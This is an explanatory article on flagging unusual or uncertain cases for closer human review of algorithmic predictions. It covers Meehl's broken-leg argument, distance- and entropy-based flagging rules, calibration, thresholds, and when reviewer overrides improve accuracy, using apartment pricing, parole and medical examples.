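# Flagging unusual cases for closer human review of algorithmic predictions

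## What it means to flag a case for closer review

Parole boards, lenders, hospitals and property firms often use an algorithm to predict something about a case, such as the chance that a prisoner will reoffend or the price that an apartment will fetch. In many of these arrangements, a person sees the prediction, accepts or changes it, and is responsible for the result. Some systems also flag a minority of cases, marking them as odd, difficult or doubtful so that the person looks at them longer before accepting the prediction. The hope is that people will spend their limited attention on the cases where the algorithm is most likely to be wrong.

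*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) gives a small, clear example. Its model prices apartments on the Upper West Side of New York at $350,000 per bathroom plus $1,000 per square foot, minus $260,000. One apartment has 726 square feet, one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model prices it at $1,516,000. The two extra bathrooms account for $700,000 of that. Some of the people asked to estimate the apartment's price saw a red warning that it had "an unusual combination of # Bedrooms and # Bathrooms", with a request to take this into account.

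The researchers invented that apartment, so it has no true price. Their data also include a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms and 750 square feet. It sold for $649,000, but the formula gives $1,190,000. The formula adds up bathrooms without regard to how many bedrooms they serve, which is probably why its estimate is too high.

The arrangement has five parts. The prediction is the model's output for one case. The flagging rule determines which cases get a flag. Here the researchers picked the apartments themselves, though they suggest that a working system could use a second model trained for the job. The message is what appears on the screen, and it is distinct from the rule because the same apartments could be flagged with quite different wording. The reviewer is the person who sees the prediction and any message. The decision is what the reviewer settles on, in this case a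 price.

Flags are mainly meant to reduce over-reliance, which means accepting a wrong prediction. Over-reliance is defined by the outcome, regardless of effort, so a reviewer who studies the three-bathroom apartment for ten minutes and then accepts an inflated price has over-relied just as much as one who accepts it immediately. Price errors vary in size, so someone has to decide how large an error counts as wrong. The opposite of over-reliance is a mistaken override, which means overturning a correct prediction. Closer review can lead to either mistake, because the reviewer may still accept a wrong prediction or may change a correct one.

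### The broken leg

The usual argument for expecting a person to do better than a formula on unusual cases comes from Paul Meehl, an American psychologist whose 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* compared clinicians' judgment with formulas and statistical tables. Meehl sided with the formulas, within limits. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) explains that the question must have a small number of possible answers and that the clinician and the formula must work from the same data. But Meehl also described a kind of case in which following the formula would be absurd.

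*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) retells the broken-leg example. A sociologist who studies leisure has an equation for predicting whether people will go to the movies on a given night. For Professor X on a particular Friday, it gives a probability of .84. The sociologist then learns that the professor broke his thigh bone a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Nobody would stick with .84, but the equation may still be sound. It uses occupation, age and similar facts, perhaps including the professor's past habits. It leaves out broken legs because so few people have one on any given Friday that including them would hardly be worthwhile.

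Grove and Meehl argue that even facts this rare can't safely be ignored, because a wrong guess matters to the person it concerns, and because many different rare facts may together affect a sizable share of cases. In business forecasting, *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) lists a supply shortage, a recent change of trend and a planned promotion as facts that a human forecaster may know but the model may lack.

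A person reviewing a case can know a decisive fact that the formula lacks. In a passage that Recht quotes, Meehl granted that clinicians might have a special gift for "noticing the unusual", but he added that their guesses should be judged as the formula's are, by how often they are correct.

On that test he was pessimistic. Take predictions with a yes-or-no outcome and let a clinician override the formula whenever there seems to be a broken leg. In the cases where the two agree, they have the same success rate, so any difference between them must come from the overrides. Suppose a clinician overrides the formula in ten cases out of a hundred and is right in six. Six errors disappear, four new ones take their place, and the clinician finishes two cases ahead. If overrides were usually right, then, clinicians would beat formulas overall. Grove and Meehl's review of the comparative studies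 found that they almost never do, although most of the studies gave the clinicians extra information. They conclude that overrides of this kind tend to be wrong. (Where clinician and formula merely tie, the arithmetic shows only that the overrides were right about half the time, which is still no recommendation.)

The real broken leg is persuasive because anyone can see the cast, and everyone knows that a person in a hip cast will almost certainly stay home that evening. A parole board that sets aside a risk score because a prisoner seems to have changed cannot be sure that the change is real, or how much such a change affects reoffending. People also remember the overrides that worked and forget the others. Behavioral Scientist's *Don't Touch the Computer* describes the resulting habit as "seeing broken legs everywhere".

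Grove and Meehl do allow for some overrides. Many disagreements between clinician and formula arise because the clinician weighs the same information less well or less consistently, not because of special facts. These errors could outweigh a smaller number of sound overrides. If so, telling clinicians never to override would make matters worse. They advise clinicians to override only in clear cases and to set a high threshold. They called the question very important and knew of no study that addressed it.

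A flag can point only to what is already in the data. Nobody has recorded the professor's broken leg, so his case would look ordinary and no software would flag it. The strongest reason for keeping a person involved, that they may know a fact the model lacks, therefore applies to many cases that will never be flagged. With the three-bathroom apartment, the warning gives the reviewer no new facts, since the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms were already on the screen. The reviewer may add an understanding of what those numbers mean together, for instance that a buyer is unlikely to pay $350,000 for a third bathroom in a one-bedroom home. That is a weaker advantage than the one in Meehl's example, and whether people have it will vary from one kind of decision to another.

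### Predictions, flagging rule and reviewer

When a flagging system leads to poor decisions, the fault may lie in the predictions, the flagging rule or the reviewer's judgment. People easily confuse these, and can say "the AI was wrong" when they mean any of them.

Prediction quality depends on how often, and by how much, the predictions are wrong before anyone reviews them. A flagging rule is judged separately, by how well it finds those errors. One measure is flag precision, the share of flagged cases in which the prediction is wrong. High precision is not enough, because a rule can flag very few cases, all of them correctly, and still miss most of the errors. The apartment data include an error that a search for odd combinations would never find. A very ordinary apartment, with one bedroom, one bathroom and 788 square feet, sold for $1,170,000, but the formula gives $878,000.

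Measuring the reviewer's judgment requires two rates. The correction rate is the share of wrong predictions that the reviewer corrects, and the mistaken override rate is the share of correct predictions that the reviewer overturns. Either rate is misleading on its own. With yes-or-no predictions, for example, a reviewer who reversed every prediction would have a perfect correction rate but would also overturn every correct one.

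These qualities are distinct, but their measurements depend on one another. Suppose the property firm replaces its formula with a better model that has learned what a third bathroom is worth in a one-bedroom home. The unchanged flagging rule still correctly marks the same apartments as odd, but the predictions for them are now about right, so flag precision collapses. A reviewer who had rightly learned to mark down every flagged apartment now introduces errors by doing the same.

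### Two meanings of "independent of model quality"

The claim that flagging helps independently of the model's quality can mean two things, and evidence for one can be mistaken for evidence for the other.

The phrase may describe a way of testing what a flag does. An experimenter shows two groups of people the same cases and predictions but gives the flag to only one group, so the model cannot explain a difference between them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues kept apartments and predictions identical, varied only the presentation, and randomly assigned people to see the warning. This design is sound and isolates the effect of the flag for the particular predictions used in the experiment.

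The phrase may also be a claim that a flag improves decisions by the same amount whether the predictions are good or poor. Testing this claim requires at least two models of different quality, no matter how many people take part. The experimenter would show each model's predictions with and without flags, then compare how much the flags improve decisions for each model.

The apartment experiment cannot distinguish a warning that makes people more discerning from one that just makes them lower their estimates. It put the warning on two apartments, the one already described and a still stranger one with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, which the formula prices at $1,140,000. The researchers chose both because the formula was bound to overprice them, so any message that lowered people's estimates would count as an improvement. If the model had priced the same apartments sensibly, lowering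 the estimates would have been a mistake. People might instead have looked again, found the price reasonable and left it alone, in which case the flag would have taken a little time and done no harm.

No experiment is needed to show that the claim about results, taken strictly, is false for a model that never errs. There are no errors to correct, so flagging a case can only take up a reviewer's time or lead them to override a correct prediction. It is still unclear how the benefit changes across the models of middling quality that organizations actually use.

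### Unusual cases, uncertain predictions and withheld predictions

Flags can mean different things. The apartment warning is about the case, whose features, or their combination, are rare in the data the model learned from. It doesn't directly indicate anything about the prediction, which may be fine. Other flags mean that the model has low confidence in its prediction.

Unusual cases are often not the ones where a prediction is uncertain. The pricing formula returns $1,516,000 for the unusual three-bathroom apartment with no indication of uncertainty, because it only adds up numbers. A parole scale from the 1920s that Recht describes illustrates the reverse situation. The sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 favorable factors each prisoner had. Of the 68 men with at least 16, one committed another crime; of the 25 with fewer than five, 19 did. Burgess set the cutoff at ten.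 A man who scores exactly ten may have a record like hundreds of others in the files, so a search for rare cases would not flag him, yet the scale gives little guidance about him.

The reviewer can do different things with each message. "This apartment has an odd number of bathrooms for its bedrooms" points to something specific that a person who knows about apartments can assess. "The model's prediction of this price is uncertain" suggests giving the prediction less weight, but the reviewer must still work out what the problem is and whether a person could solve it. Some outcomes are hard for anyone to predict. The parole board may be no better than the scale at predicting what the man who scores ten will do, and a longer look at his file will not necessarily change that.

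A system can go further and withhold predictions it classifies as unreliable. A reviewer who sees $1,516,000 next to a warning still has that figure in mind while estimating, and may settle on a price too close to it. Withholding the figure prevents this, but the reviewer also loses any withheld predictions that were right, and must work without help on what may be the hardest cases.

Withholding predictions also distorts comparisons of accuracy. Grove and Meehl excluded comparisons in which clinicians could reserve judgment on some people while the formula had to predict for everyone, because the clinicians could have looked good merely by avoiding the difficult cases. A model that withholds its doubtful predictions gains the same advantage, since its accuracy on the predictions it shows will rise even if the final decisions across all cases are no better.

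## How a system decides that a case is unusual or hard

Most flagging rules give each case a score, then flag every case whose score passes a threshold. The rules differ mainly in what goes into the score, which may be the facts of the case, the model's own output, the outputs of several models, or a record of past errors. People can also skip the score and write a rule by hand.

### Distance from the training data

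One way to find unusual cases is to measure how far each one lies from the model's training cases. The system computes this distance from the case's features, and the distance has to reflect odd combinations of values as well as extreme values.

Apartments with more bedrooms usually have more bathrooms. Suppose the two counts have a correlation of 0.8, and each is rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Apartment A scores 1.5 on both. Apartment B scores 1.5 on bathrooms and −1.5 on bedrooms. None of these scores is remarkable alone, because about 13% of cases in a normal distribution lie at least that far from the average. Both apartments are also the same straight-line distance from the average, 2.12.

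Mahalanobis distance adjusts for the correlation. For two standardized features x and y with correlation r, its square is

d² = (x² − 2rxy + y²) / (1 − r²)

For Apartment A this gives (2.25 − 3.6 + 2.25) / 0.36 = 2.5. For Apartment B the middle term changes sign, giving (2.25 + 3.6 + 2.25) / 0.36 = 22.5. If the two features follow a joint normal distribution, only 1% of cases have a squared distance above 9.21, so a rule with that cutoff flags B and passes A. About 29% of apartments would lie farther out than A, and about one in 77,000 farther out than B. With more features, the formula becomes d² = (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ), where x is the list of the case's values, μ the list of averages and Σ the table of variances and covariances.

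Mahalanobis distance treats the training data as a single cloud around an average, so it fails when the data form separate clumps. Suppose a firm has sold three small apartments of 500, 510 and 520 square feet and three large ones of 1,500, 1,510 and 1,520. The average is 1,010 square feet. A new apartment of 1,000 square feet would count as typical because it is close to that average, even though the firm has never sold one near that size.

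Nearest-neighbor distance avoids this problem by comparing the case with the most similar past cases. *ProQSAR* (2026), a software framework for predicting the properties of molecules, for example, uses the average distance to the k nearest training cases. With k set to three, the 1,000-square-foot apartment has a distance of 490, while a 505-square-foot one has a distance of about 8.

Both distances depend on the choice of features. Once standardized, an irrelevant feature such as the apartment number counts as much as floor area, and enough of these can hide a real oddity. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in image classifiers. They tried to detect images from outside the collection a classifier had learned from. Mahalanobis distance performed better by more than ten percentage points on average when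 they kept only the most useful features. But the useful features differed from one kind of outside image to another, so nobody could choose them without knowing in advance which kind would turn up.

### The model's own uncertainty

A model that outputs probabilities already supplies something to flag on. For a yes-or-no prediction with probability p, a common measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits:

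H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

With two possible outcomes, entropy is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and falls to 0 as p approaches 0 or 1, so ranking cases by entropy is the same as ranking them by how close p is to 0.5. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unequal Uncertainty* that an entropy threshold is equivalent to a band of probabilities. A threshold of 0.9 bits, for instance, flags every prediction between about 0.32 and 0.68.

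How well these flags find errors depends partly on calibration. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the event occurs, so that among cases with a predicted probability of 0.8, the event occurs 80% of the time. If a perfectly calibrated model always predicts the likelier outcome, its predictions inside the flagged band are wrong between 32% and 50% of the time. Flag precision therefore can't exceed one half, and a reviewer who overturned every flagged prediction would usually create more errors than they fixed. Errors also occur outside the band. A thousand cases at 0.97 contain about 30 errors, but none of these cases is flagged because each has an entropy of only about 0.19 bits.

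The problem is worse when the predicted probability of 0.97 is itself wrong. A model trained on very few cases of some rare kind may return 0.97 when the true probability is 0.6. The entropy is still 0.19 bits, so the system does not flag the case, even though it is the kind that human review is meant to catch.

The usual summary of calibration is expected calibration error. To compute it, an analyst sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of predictions that were correct:

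ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m and n is the total. This average can hide poor calibration on rare cases. Suppose a bin has 1,100 predictions, all at 90% confidence, and the model gets 920 of 1,000 ordinary cases right but only 70 of 100 rare ones. It is right on 990 of 1,100 overall, or exactly 90%, so the calibration error for the bin is zero. Sargeant and colleagues warn that probabilities can be off in the same way for particular demographic groups.

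### Disagreement between models

One method is to train several models for the same task and flag the cases where their predictions differ. The models should be about equally accurate, because if one is much worse than the others, most of the differences will come from its mistakes.

Li and colleagues describe the standard way to separate disagreement between models from other uncertainty. Disagreement is the entropy of the models' average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. If two models predict probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, their average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each prediction has an entropy of about 0.29 bits, so disagreement accounts for the other 0.71. If both models predict 0.5, the average still has an entropy of 1 bit, but so does each prediction, so the disagreement is zero. More data might resolve the disagreement in the first case,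 but the outcome in the second may be impossible to predict.

This rule misses mistakes that all the models make, and models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes. More training data can even make disagreement less useful for spotting unusual cases. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on images of airplanes, dogs and trucks, using a method that represents many plausible models at once. As they added training data, the plausible models converged and the classifier got worse at detecting images unlike those it was trained on.

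### A second model that predicts errors

A more direct approach is to train a second model to predict the first one's errors. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, did this in a simulation of emergency departments, where the second model, or auditor, determined which predictions clinicians saw. One auditor was a logistic regression, a simple formula that weighs its inputs to produce a probability. Its inputs were the first model's prediction, the uncertainty of that prediction and the clinician's assessment of the patient, so it can run only after the clinician has made that assessment. Another auditor used decision trees, which sort patients into subgroups by their characteristics.

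The auditor's weak point is its record of errors, which Brown and colleagues took from the same patients the first model had learned from. A flexible model usually fits those patients better than new ones, so the record contains too few errors and perhaps the wrong kind. The researchers acknowledge that such an auditor may not work on new data. Holding some cases back from the first model and collecting its errors on those would help, though this leaves less data for training. Even then, an auditor can learn only from errors that someone has found and recorded.

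### Rules written by hand

The simplest rules state a condition in words, such as "flag any apartment with more bathrooms than bedrooms." *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (2026) recommends alerts for patients whose values fall outside the ranges in the training data. A reviewer can easily understand why such a rule flagged a case. But checking each value separately would not flag Apartment B, and somebody has to think of a combination of values before writing a rule for it.

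Hand-written rules can also be based on a known limitation of the model. *Benchmarking machine learning and molecular dynamics methods* (2026) concerns predicting properties of organic liquids, including viscosity. The model could not predict viscosities much above the highest in its training data, so predictions near that maximum risked being too low. The researchers therefore flagged any prediction above the 90th percentile of the training values.

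Researchers in one study had 40 problem molecules, 21 with chemistry that was new to the model and 19 with high viscosity. Mahalanobis distance flagged all 21 of the chemically new ones, nearest-neighbor distance flagged 17, and disagreement among models trained on different parts of the data flagged one. Mahalanobis distance and a hand-written rule together caught all 40, with a combined cutoff that would flag 15% of the training set. That is a good result, but the sample is small and the two rules match two problems the researchers already knew about.

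### Unusual cases and hard cases

Here, a hard case is one where the model's prediction is likely to be wrong. Unusual cases are sometimes hard, but ordinary ones can be too, as the apartment and prisoner examples in the previous section show.

| | Prediction likely to be right | Prediction likely to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary case** | A one-bedroom, one-bathroom apartment at a typical price | A prisoner with exactly ten of Burgess's 21 favorable factors |
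| **Unusual case** | A prisoner with 20 of the 21 favorable factors | A one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms |

A distance rule flags the cases in the bottom row, including the prisoner with 20 favorable factors, whose prediction needs no special attention. If the model is well calibrated, an entropy rule flags the prisoner with exactly ten favorable factors. It misses the three-bathroom apartment if the model's prediction for that apartment is confident and wrong.

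Li and colleagues found both kinds of mismatch in photographs. Images from the classifiers' usual collection had high uncertainty when they showed several objects and more than one label was correct, while foreign images often had low uncertainty. When the researchers set thresholds that let 95% of familiar images through, more than 60% of foreign images also got through on average. In their example, a classifier for cats and dogs may confidently label a picture of an airplane a dog if the picture happens to contain the features that separate dogs from cats. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) accordingly treats detecting foreign inputs and predicting errors as complementary tasks.

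### Entropy flags in intensive care

Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, tested entropy as a flagging rule on hospital data. Their models estimated the probability that an intensive-care patient had each of 25 conditions, such as kidney failure and shock. Each of the 7,841 training examples paired measurements from the patient's electronic record with a chest X-ray. One model used only the records, one used only the X-rays, and three combined them. For each condition, the researchers removed the predictions with the highest entropy, as if passing them to a clinician, and measured performance on the rest at a range of thresholds.

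The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If entropy identified the bad predictions, AUROC should rise as those predictions are removed. MedFuse, the best of the combined models, had an AUROC of 0.739 on all cases but averaged 0.705 across the thresholds. For acute cerebrovascular disease, which includes stroke, its AUROC fell from 0.856 to 0.560. It rose for some common conditions, such as fluid and electrolyte disorders (from 0.718 to 0.755).

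The researchers trace the failures to calibration. MedFuse's average calibration error was only 2.08 percentage points when they pooled all patients. Among patients who actually had the condition, it averaged 49.2. The rarer conditions generally fared worst:

| Condition | Share of training examples | Calibration error, all patients | Error among patients with the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other upper respiratory disease | 6.3% | 0.7 | 92.1 |
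| Gastrointestinal hemorrhage | 7.1% | 1.1 | 89.6 |
| Acute myocardial infarction | 8.6% | 0.8 | 86.9 |
| Disorders of lipid metabolism | 41.1% | 3.6 | 12.5 |
| Essential hypertension | 44.1% | 1.9 | 12.6 |
| Fluid and electrolyte disorders | 45.5% | 3.4 | 12.1 |

The figures in the last column can be high even when a model is well calibrated overall. About 7% of patients have a gastrointestinal hemorrhage, so a model that gave every patient a 7% chance of one would be perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense, yet its error among the bleeding patients would be 93 points. A high figure for a rare condition may therefore mean only that the model can't tell who has it. The researchers call this overconfidence, and for the bleeding patients it is, because the model confidently predicts that they are not bleeding. Under either description, the problem is serious for flagging, because a bleeding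 patient with a predicted probability of 10% has an entropy of 0.47 bits and would not be flagged at a threshold of 0.9.

The drop in AUROC is also hard to interpret. For a rare condition, the uncertain predictions are mostly those for patients who seem likeliest to have it. Removing them leaves many patients with similar low scores and very few who are ill, and AUROC can fall sharply even if nearly all the remaining predictions are right. Lechuga López and colleagues note this effect at extreme thresholds. Their results are good evidence that entropy can leave missed diagnoses unflagged, but AUROC does not give the error rate among unflagged predictions, which a hospital would also want to know.

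Rarity is only part of the explanation. Conduction disorders, which affect the heart's electrical system, appeared in only 10.8% of training examples, but AUROC held steady at about 0.82 as uncertain cases were removed. The X-rays were very informative about these disorders, and the model using only X-rays reached an AUROC of 0.814.

The researchers also tried repairs such as temperature scaling, which divides all the model's raw outputs by one constant and so moves the probabilities toward or away from one half. This can improve calibration, but it doesn't change the ranking of cases by uncertainty, so a rule that flags the most uncertain tenth will choose the same cases. The average AUROC across thresholds stayed at 0.705. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised it to 0.764, though the gains varied widely by condition and seldom reached statistical significance.

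### How well the rules find actual errors

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, compared how well 20 scores find an image classifier's errors. The test images were harder than the training images, with blur and other damage in some sets and artistic renditions in others. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct one. The table gives averages over 77 image sets for three classifiers.

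| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's highest probability | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Nearest-neighbor distance | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Shin and Kim's combined score | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

For every classifier, confidence, meaning the highest probability the classifier gives to any label, did much better than nearest-neighbor distance. On ViT-B/16, Mahalanobis distance was worse than chance, so the wrong predictions tended to look more typical than the right ones. The test was hard for distance rules because every image in a blurred set is unusual, and recognizing the blur doesn't help to separate the images that the classifier gets right from those it gets wrong.

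Shin and Kim's own score combines confidence with a modified distance. The distance compares an image only with correctly classified training images that share its predicted label, and it leaves out the features that mainly separate one label from another, because confidence already reflects them. The gain over confidence alone was tiny on ViT-B/16. It was larger on EfficientNet-B4, where confidence was less reliable, but still under one percentage point. Shin and Kim acknowledge that their score cannot flag an image that closely resembles typical images of the wrong label.

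*Failure detection in medical image classification* (2022) compared nine confidence scores on six medical image datasets and similarly found that none of the advanced methods consistently beat the plain probability.

Distance from the training data has been a better guide to errors in chemistry than in photographs. *Trust Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined predictions of the temperature at which polymers turn from glassy to rubbery, and reported that errors tended to be larger for polymers unlike those in the training data, by several measures of distance. Chemists choose many of their input features because they bear on the property being predicted, which may be why distance is more informative there. These tests give no reason to expect one rule to work everywhere, so an organization would have to check each rule against errors from its own cases.

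### The threshold sets the number of flags

A score ranks cases, and a threshold determines how many get flagged. People often choose the threshold without considering how many errors the model makes. ProQSAR, for example, sets its cutoff at a percentile of the scores. A cutoff at the 99th percentile flags about 1% of cases that resemble the training data, whether the model is wrong on 1% or 20% of them. If a firm handles 10,000 such cases a month and the model is wrong on 400, the rule flags about 100 cases and would miss about three-quarters of the errors even if every flagged case were an error.

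Lowering the threshold catches more errors but also flags more correct predictions, and each flag takes up staff time. *BERT-AmPEP60* (2025), which predicts how strongly short protein fragments act against bacteria, measures each fragment's distance from the center of the training data. Its cutoff is based on the average distance, the standard deviation and an adjustable multiplier. For *E. coli*, predictions within the cutoff were most accurate at a multiplier of 0.5, but only 44% of the data fell within it. Raising the multiplier to 1.0 doubled that share.

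The number of flags can also change even if the threshold stays the same, because new cases may differ from old ones. *Application of AI in Tablet Development* (2026) set up several rules on earlier data and compared them on later data. In three of its comparisons, a measure called leverage placed only 23% to 44% of the later cases within the familiar range, so it would flag more than half of them. Mahalanobis distance and a simple check of minimum and maximum values placed most of the same cases within range. Standard leverage ranks cases in the same order as Mahalanobis distance, so much of the gap probably comes from the cutoffs the researchers chose.

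Thresholds can also enter earlier, in the training data. Before training an auditor to predict uncertainty, Brown and colleagues split the uncertainty scores into "high" and "low" groups of about equal size. About half of the predictions in the auditor's training data were therefore labeled highly uncertain, however good the first model was.

### Faults that a rule inherits from the model

A rule that uses the model's own confidence is least useful where that confidence is least accurate. The same fault in the model can make a prediction wrong and its confidence too high to trigger review, as with the incorrect 0.97.

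A distance based on the original features doesn't have this problem. The three-bathroom apartment is just as far from other apartments whatever price a model predicts for it. But many distance rules for images, including those that Shin and Kim tested, use features learned by the classifier itself, and these features can share its faults. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it with dogs. Mahalanobis distance on the classifier's learned features had an AUROC of 0.537 for telling dogs from the familiar images, barely better than chance. The classifier had not been trained to tell cats from dogs, so the two largely overlapped in its learned features.

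A better model can lower flag precision even when the rule uses only the original features, as it did for the property firm in the previous section, but the flagged cases may then include a larger share of the errors. Suppose the rule flags the 100 unusual cases in every 1,000. A poor model is wrong on 60 of those and on 270 of the 900 ordinary cases, so flag precision is 60%, but the flagged cases include only 18% of the errors. A better model is wrong on 40 of the unusual cases and 36 of the ordinary ones. Precision falls to 40%, but the flagged cases now include 53% of the errors because this model makes far fewer mistakes on ordinary cases.

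## When closer review makes decisions more accurate

A flag improves decisions when the extra errors reviewers correct outnumber the extra errors they introduce. The balance is easy to work out for yes-or-no predictions, because every overturned prediction either corrects an error or introduces one.

### The gain from a flag

Among the cases that a rule flags, let e be the flag precision, the share in which the prediction is wrong. Let r be the reviewer's correction rate on these cases and h the mistaken override rate. The subscript 0 marks a rate when the reviewer doesn't see the flag, and the subscript 1 marks the rate for the same cases when the reviewer does.

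Without the flag, the reviewer ends up right either by correcting a wrong prediction or by leaving a right one alone. The share of right decisions is

e × r₀ + (1 − e) × (1 − h₀)

With the flag, r₁ and h₁ replace r₀ and h₀. Subtracting the old share from the new one gives

gain per flagged case = e(r₁ − r₀) − (1 − e)(h₁ − h₀)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flag raises r from 0.40 to 0.60 and h from 0.05 to 0.10. The table shows what happens in 100 flagged cases.

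| Wrong predictions among the 100 | Extra errors corrected | Extra right predictions overturned | Net change in right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6 | 3.5 | +2.5 |
| 20 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 4.5 | −2.5 |

The correction rate rises four times as much as the mistaken override rate. But most of the flagged predictions are right, so a small rise in h can cancel a large rise in r. Setting the gain to zero gives the break-even precision:

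e* = (h₁ − h₀) / [(r₁ − r₀) + (h₁ − h₀)]

Here the break-even precision is 0.05 / 0.25, or 20%. If a flag only makes people more willing to change predictions, so that both rates rise equally, the break-even precision is 50%. Low-confidence flags from a well-calibrated model can't exceed that, so such a flag could at best leave accuracy unchanged.

The formula counts every error equally, which often makes little sense. Suppose that missing a hemorrhage is five times as bad as a false alarm, and that the flag changes r and h as before. When the flagged prediction is "no bleeding", each extra correction catches a hemorrhage that would have been missed, and each extra mistaken override causes only a false alarm. The flag then does more good than harm at any precision above 5%. When the flagged prediction is "bleeding", a mistaken override misses a hemorrhage, so the precision must be above 56%.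 A hospital might therefore want flags on only one kind of prediction.

The formula also leaves out the reviewer's time and any change in how people treat cases without a flag.

### Why r and h may not stay put

If r and h kept these values for every model, flagging would always help more when predictions were less accurate, because more of the flagged cases would contain an error to correct. There are several reasons to doubt that r and h stay the same across models.

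A poor model makes some glaring errors, which reviewers may catch without a flag. That raises r₀ and leaves less for the flag to add. A good model's errors may be too subtle for a second look to reveal, so r₁ may barely exceed r₀ there either. Reviewers who have often seen the model fail may also overturn more of its predictions, including correct ones, with or without a flag.

There is also a ceiling. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model a person who holds private information and receives an AI recommendation. One of the main forces in their model is how much the recommendation adds to what the person already knows. A flag adds no fact about the case. It can warn that a prediction is doubtful, but the reviewer still has to find the right answer in the prediction, the file and their own knowledge. (If more than half of the flagged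 predictions were wrong, the flag would point to the opposite answer, but then the software could reverse those predictions by itself.)

Suppose predictions are no better than coin tosses and the outcome is "yes" half the time, so half of the predictions are wrong. Suppose also that a reviewer working alone would be right in 70% of these cases. Since the predictions contain no information, combining them with the reviewer's judgment can't raise accuracy above 70%. With r₀ at 0.40 and h₀ at 0.05, the reviewer is right 67.5% of the time without a flag, so a flag can add at most 2.5 percentage points. With r₁ at 0.60 and h₁ at 0.10, the formula gives an accuracy of 75%, a gain of 7.5 points, but no flag, however well worded, could get this reviewer to those rates.

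Seeing a wrong prediction may also make people less accurate than they would be alone. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which participants judged defendants with support from a supposed AI system, and incorrect support affected their judgments. So when predictions are useless, flagging cases can at best restore the accuracy people would have had without the predictions.

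### How good people are at overriding predictions

*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) reports figures from which both r and h can be calculated for real experts. The study compared eight models with three radiologists on 500 chest X-rays, asking whether each patient had atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. The majority view of five other radiologists was treated as the correct answer. All eight models answered "yes" on 148 of the X-rays. The published percentages imply that 42 of those patients did not have the condition, so 28% of these predictions were wrong. The three radiologists read the X-rays without seeing any prediction. The table shows what would have happened if each radiologist's reading had replaced the models' answer.

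| | Correction rate | Mistaken override rate | Errors corrected | Right predictions overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 42.9% | 16.0% | 18 | 17 |
| Radiologist 2 | 47.6% | 27.4% | 20 | 29 |
| Radiologist 3 | 19.0% | 6.6% | 8 | 7 |

Alur and colleagues conclude that the radiologists outperform every model on these patients. They base this on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely a set of answers follows the truth. The models score zero because they gave the same answer every time. Two of the radiologists each made one more correct decision than the models, and the third made nine fewer. All three overturned a larger share of the wrong predictions than of the right ones, so they did use information that the models' answer left out. With 28% of the predictions wrong and all errors counted equally, that information was at best barely enough to make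 their decisions more accurate than the models'.

A radiologist who saw the models' answer and overturned it only when confident might do better than these unaided readings. But the radiologist would first have to know which X-rays to recheck, and a rule that flags X-rays on which the models' yes-or-no answers differ would not flag any of the 148.

#### Knowing something the model does not

Reviewers can have useful information that a formula lacks and still be less accurate than the formula, so comparing their accuracy doesn't show whether they have such information. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test that does. It pairs cases with similar model inputs, swaps the experts' decisions within randomly chosen pairs, and counts the errors again. If the experts know nothing beyond the model's inputs, swapping should add errors about as often as it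 removes them. If the original decisions are consistently better than the swapped ones, the experts were using information outside those inputs.

The researchers applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. The formula was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for nine facts such as pulse, blood pressure and hemoglobin. Doctors decided whether to admit each patient. The researchers counted an admission as right if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as wrong if the patient died or came back within 30 days.

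In 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine facts, swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in two. It would have made no difference in the other 956, because the doctors had made the same decision for both patients or both patients had the same outcome. The imbalance between 42 and two is very unlikely to be luck. The doctors may have asked about blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely and are not part of the score.

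The same doctors made the right decision for only 55% of patients. Admitting only patients with a score above 7 would have been right for 79%, but it would have meant sending home 27% of the patients who needed a hospital. The doctors sent home only about 1% of them, so the comparison is unfair to the doctors. Admitting everyone with a score above zero would have been about as cautious as the doctors were. With that rule, 19% of the patients who didn't need admission would have been correctly discharged, compared with 24% under the doctors.

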